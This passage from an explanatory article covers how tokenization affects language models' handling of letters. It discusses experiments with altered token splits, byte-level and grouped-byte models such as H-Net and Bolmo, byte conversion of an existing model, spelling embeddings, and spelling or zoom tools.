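Models can do this only after instruction training, which teaches them to answer requests. Earlier versions, trained only to continue text, wrote garbled words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions treat the unusual tokens as misspellings. The earlier versions would then imitate the misspellings because they are continuing the same text, while the instruction-trained versions write a separate reply.

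The researchers then chose four tasks where splitting the input into different tokens ought to help Llama 3.1. For arithmetic, they grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left. For the other tasks, they split the text into single characters.

| Task | Usual tokens | Changed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
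| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result is the clearest. The model received familiar tokens of up to three digits in both cases, but its accuracy nearly doubled when the tokens lined up by place value.

Letter counting improved much less. With every letter in its own token, wrong answers fell from 33.5% to 26.5%. Some of the remaining mistakes may be new, because the model had little practice reading words in this form. On CUTE, a benchmark which tests spelling and the ability to insert, delete, replace and swap letters or words, splitting the input into single characters lowered the scores of all three models by 5.7 to 15.3 points.

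### Rebuilding words from their letters

Models process text split into single characters partly by putting the words back together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models only letters and searched their internal activity for the tokens they would normally receive. At every layer, they compared the activity at each letter with the model's embedding table and listed the five best matches. A token counted as recovered if it appeared in any of these lists. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B recovered 96.8% of the tokens at its best layer.

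To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed the part of the activity that pointed to each one. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed it from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started at later layers. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy.

The rebuilt words therefore seem to contribute to the answers, but they don't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points.

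Word recovery may be one reason why separate letters help less than expected. A model that has turned the ten letters back into "strawberry" may answer from what it has learned about the word. But Yang and colleagues used ordinary questions, for which rebuilding the words makes sense, so their experiments don't show whether models also do this when asked about the letters.

### Models that read bytes

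Developers can also train a model on bytes from the start. Its basic vocabulary then has 256 entries, one for each possible byte, and every unaccented English letter has its own position in the input.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) compares byte-level models with token-based models, which use an ordinary tokenizer. The table gives the range of scores on three CUTE tasks across five pairs of models, after fine-tuning on text.

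| Task | Token-based models | Byte models |
|---|---|---|
| Spell an ordinary word | 52–82% | 99.8–100% |
| Spell a random string | 99–99.8% | 99–100% |
| Insert a letter | 17–32% | 99–99.8% |

Each token-based model used the same weights for both spelling tasks, yet it spelled random strings almost perfectly and often failed on real words. The most likely explanation is that random strings have shorter tokens, which expose their letters.

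Edman and Fraser (2026) note in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that token-based models can score close to 100% on character tasks in Amharic, an Ethiopian language that barely appears in the models' training data. Edman and Fraser suggest this is because tokenizers typically have no merges for its script, so the models receive Amharic text as bytes.

A model that reads bytes instead of tokens can fit less text in its context window. At about four characters per token, a window of 100,000 tokens holds about 400,000 characters of English, while a window of 100,000 bytes holds only 100,000. The same byte window holds about 50,000 Russian letters, which take two bytes each, or about 33,000 Chinese characters, most of which take three.

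Splitting a text of 400,000 characters into bytes instead of tokens also increases computation, because the network has four times as many positions to process. Standard attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons rises about sixteenfold, from 5 billion to 80 billion.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) reports that a plain byte model averaged 44.1% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for a token-based model that used the same amount of computation per byte of text.

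### Grouping bytes inside the model

Most recent byte models avoid much of this cost by grouping the bytes themselves. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, introduced a model that does so according to how predictable the text is. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, describe the steps:

1. A small language model reads the bytes and estimates how uncertain each next byte is.
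2. Where the uncertainty is high, a new group begins. The start of a word is usually hard to predict, while the "erry" after "strawb" is easy, so those four letters can share a group. Groups average about four bytes.
3. A small encoder turns each group into one embedding.
4. A large network, which does most of the computation, processes these embeddings.
5. A small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

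The Byte Latent Transformer's large network handles about as many items as it would with ordinary tokens. According to *Toward LLMs That Understand Misspellings*, the model averaged 61.1% on seven tests of language and coding, compared with 60.0% for a Llama 3 model that used a similar amount of computation.

The model of Hwang and colleagues, called H-Net, learns where to divide the text as part of its main training. An encoder produces a list of numbers for each byte, and H-Net measures how similar each list is to the one before. The similarity, c, runs from −1 for opposite lists to 1 for lists that point the same way, and the score for a boundary is

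p = (1 − c) / 2

A new group starts when the score p is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.6 gives a score of 0.2, so there is no boundary, while a similarity of −0.2 gives a score of 0.6 and starts a new group. Only the lists at the boundaries go on to the main network.

A yes-or-no decision is hard to train because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. H-Net blends the output for an uncertain group with the output for the group before it, so that training can adjust the boundaries gradually. It can also repeat the process to combine groups into larger ones.

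With equal data and computation, the larger H-Net with two levels of grouping averaged 58.2% on the general benchmarks, and the token-based model averaged 55.5%. The difference was much larger on altered text. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, putting the text in capitals lowered H-Net's score from 62.2% to 61.7% and the token-based model's from 58.0% to 43.0%. Capitals change the bytes as well as the tokens, but a byte model has only 26 pairs of letters to connect, while a token-based model has to connect different tokens for thousands of words.

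Using bytes as input seems to matter more than learning where to divide them. In the smaller models of Hwang and colleagues, one level of learned grouping predicted text as well as dividing it at spaces (both 0.755 bits per byte). *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports 1.297 bits per byte with learned boundaries and 1.299 with boundaries from a BPE tokenizer. Other designs may gain more. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) describes a 680-million-parameter model that outperformed a 1.5-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and handled typing errors and changes of case better.

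Grouping bytes doesn't by itself make generation fast, because the small decoder still produces one byte at a time. Kallini and colleagues trained a decoder to fill in a block of blanks several bytes at a time. They estimate that this cuts the data the computer has to move by more than half, and can cut it by up to 92% with some loss of quality. In another version, the decoder drafts several bytes ahead and the full model checks them, keeping only those before the first mismatch. This reduces data movement by up to 77% without lowering the scores.

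### Why byte models still fail on letters

Byte models receive every letter, yet they often do poorly on letter tasks. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier byte models on CUTE, where the models scored from 50.8% to 54.2%, compared with 56.9% for the token-based Olmo 3. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports a similar failure for AU-Net 2, which also groups its bytes. It spelled 97.3% of words correctly but inserted letters correctly only 7.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a token-based model. AU-Net 2 evidently had access to the letters, so its difficulty was editing them.

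Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 may have learned about letters by training on much more text than the byte models. Practice can also make a large difference. They made their own model, Bolmo, by converting Olmo 3 to bytes and training it further on a mix that included exercises like those in CUTE, and it scored 78.6% on CUTE.

But Edman and Fraser report 72.9% for Bolmo's token-based counterpart, which is evidently Olmo 3 after further training on the same mix. If so, about 16 of the 22 points Bolmo gained came from the extra training and only about 6 from the switch to bytes.

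Edman and Fraser found that the grouping itself is another cause. They trained small models that differed in how many layers processed bytes and how many processed whole words. They then trained all of them on CUTE tasks, either alone or as 1% of a mix with ordinary text. The table shows the results for models with 24 layers.

| Model | Practice on CUTE only | CUTE as 1% of the mix | Relative speed in use |
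|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer works on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers alternate | 91.8% | 44.3% | 1.9 |
| Grouped early, as in the Byte Latent Transformer | 92.0% | 17.8% | 1.9 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.6 |

With enough training, all the byte models could do the tasks, but the token-based model could not. When training was limited, the model that grouped its bytes early did even worse than the token-based one.

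Attention explains much of the difference. In a smaller model where ten of the 12 layers were word-level, letting attention in those layers work on bytes raised the average score from 0.1% to 44.0%. Making the same change to the other main part of each layer, which processes each position separately, raised it only to 2.6%. A model apparently needs to be able to move information between individual letters to edit them.

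Once a grouped byte model has packed several letters into one embedding, most of its layers have much the same problem as those of a token-based model. The poor results of grouped byte models are therefore weak evidence against tokenization as a cause of letter errors.

### Turning an existing model into a byte model

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, without grouping bytes. They reduced its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 (the 256 bytes, special symbols and spare slots), kept the other weights and trained the model further, mainly on encyclopedia text and dictionary entries. The table compares the original and converted models when they answer without reasoning tokens.

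| Task | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter (English) | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter (English) | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Swap letters (English) | 11.0% | 22.5% |
| Swap words (English) | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Count characters (Chinese) | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Give the number of strokes in a character (Chinese) | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Find the character that sounds the same (Chinese) | 96.5% | 57.5% |

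The byte version was much better at replacing and inserting letters, as expected if tokens had hidden them. But it also got better at swapping whole words, which doesn't require knowing their letters, so the further training may account for some of the gains. To separate this from the effect of byte input, the original model would have needed the same training, which Minixhofer and colleagues did give Olmo 3.

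Reasoning tokens, which let a model spell words out, nearly closed the gap. With them, the original model scored 89.4% on CUTE and the byte version scored 91.2%.

The losses in Chinese show that a new input format can make some features harder to recover. The original model nearly always received a Chinese character whole, alone or with others in a token, and had learned how it sounds. In the byte version, each character arrives as three bytes that carry no information about its sound, so the model had to relearn how the characters sound. Even with reasoning, the byte version found 88% of the matching sounds, while the original found 99%.

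On most tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the two versions scored about the same. The byte version scored about 4.5 points lower on a Chinese exam and, without reasoning, 4 to 6 points lower on following instructions. It also lost the ability to use languages that its further training had left out. In an automatic check of 22 languages without reasoning, the original could translate and answer properly in 21 and the byte version in 11.

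Each step took about the same time in both versions, but the original generated 115 English characters per second and the byte version generated only 24. The byte version also took 29.6 seconds to start answering a 65,536-byte Chinese prompt, compared with 4.5 seconds for the original. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of that delay to less well-tuned software.

### Teaching spelling without giving up tokens

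Developers who want to keep the speed that tokens provide can vary how the tokenizer splits words during training. BPE-dropout does this by skipping each merge with some probability. The toy tokenizer described earlier builds the last token of "newest" in three merges. If it skips each merge 10% of the time, it produces the usual tokens in about 73% of cases (0.9³). In 10% of cases it stops before the first merge, and the model receives the word as single letters.

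After the text is tokenized, a related method called StochasTok randomly splits some tokens into pairs of smaller tokens from the vocabulary. Both methods show the model the same word in several forms, so it can learn which smaller pieces a token contains. But they rarely split a long word all the way into single letters, and in normal use the model still receives the usual tokens and has to recall the letters.

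*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* puts the spelling into the embedding instead. Each of the 256 bytes gets an embedding of its own. For every token, the model takes the embeddings of its first 16 bytes, marks each with its position in the token, and adds them up. It scales the sum and averages it with the ordinary embedding:

e_bee = (e_tok + e_chars) / 2

The input stays as short as before, and the extra computation is negligible. Models with these embeddings predicted text about as well as ordinary models that used 8% more computation. Most of this benefit came from which letters a token contains rather than from their order. Test loss was 2.912 with ordinary embeddings, 2.897 with the new ones, and 2.899 with the new ones when the marks for position were left out.

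Including the spelling of words in the input of a model with about 900 million parameters raised its accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, though it still got most counts wrong. Accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. The versions with and without the spelling both scored 0% at reversing a word and usually wrote it forwards. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, so the comparison is unusually well controlled.

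### Tools that spell or zoom

A model can also keep its usual input and call a tool when it needs more detail. A spelling tool would take "strawberry" and return ten single-letter tokens, which the model could then count. A zoom tool would crop and enlarge part of an image.

The case for tools that crop and enlarge images is that detail takes up space in the context window only when the model needs it. If an image encoder uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a figure 16 pixels wide is half a patch wide, and enlarging it to four times that width makes it span two patches. The model can also choose the crop after reading the question, while the first encoding of an image usually doesn't depend on the question.

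The tool has to work from the original file, because enlarging the reduced copy that the encoder received can't restore lost detail.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who has warned about the effects of BPE since GPT-2, accepts that a tool may work for "strawberry" but doesn't think it is a general solution, because the model first has to infer that something is hidden and identify what to look for. In the Pokémon example, a program could check a particular pixel to tell whether a tree is removable, but the model would have to specify the pixel and the colour to look for. People recognise the tree by its overall shape, which isn't in any one pixel, just as rhyme isn't in any one letter. A model could consult a rhyming dictionary, but no similar reference exists for most properties that might matter.

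One reply is that rhyme is a poor example, because spelling doesn't fully determine sound. "Read" rhymes with "bead" in the present tense and with "bed" in the past, and the letters alone don't show which is meant. Gwern answers that English spelling still indicates a good deal about pronunciation. That seems right, so a model trained on letters could learn patterns of sound that it wouldn't learn from occasional calls to a spelling tool. The Chinese results of Zhang and colleagues don't test this, because the bytes of a Chinese character don't indicate its sound as letters do.

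Defenders of tools also point out that people look more closely when they need to, and that training could make using a zoom tool as routine for a model as moving the eyes is for a person. OpenAI's o3 could already zoom and pan in 2025.

The evidence so far supports part of each position. Python helped every model in Moonshot AI's comparison on BabyVision, so the models could often use a tool effectively. But ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen" without calling on the stronger model available, and looking more closely at the tree in Pokémon wouldn't have shown Claude Opus 4.7 that the tree could be cut.

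An experiment could separate these problems by giving a model the same questions under three conditions: without a tool, with a tool it may use, and with the relevant letters or enlarged image already supplied. If the model succeeds only when the detail is supplied, it can use the detail but doesn't look for it when or where it should. If it fails even then, the problem is how it uses the detail, and a better tool for finding it won't help.
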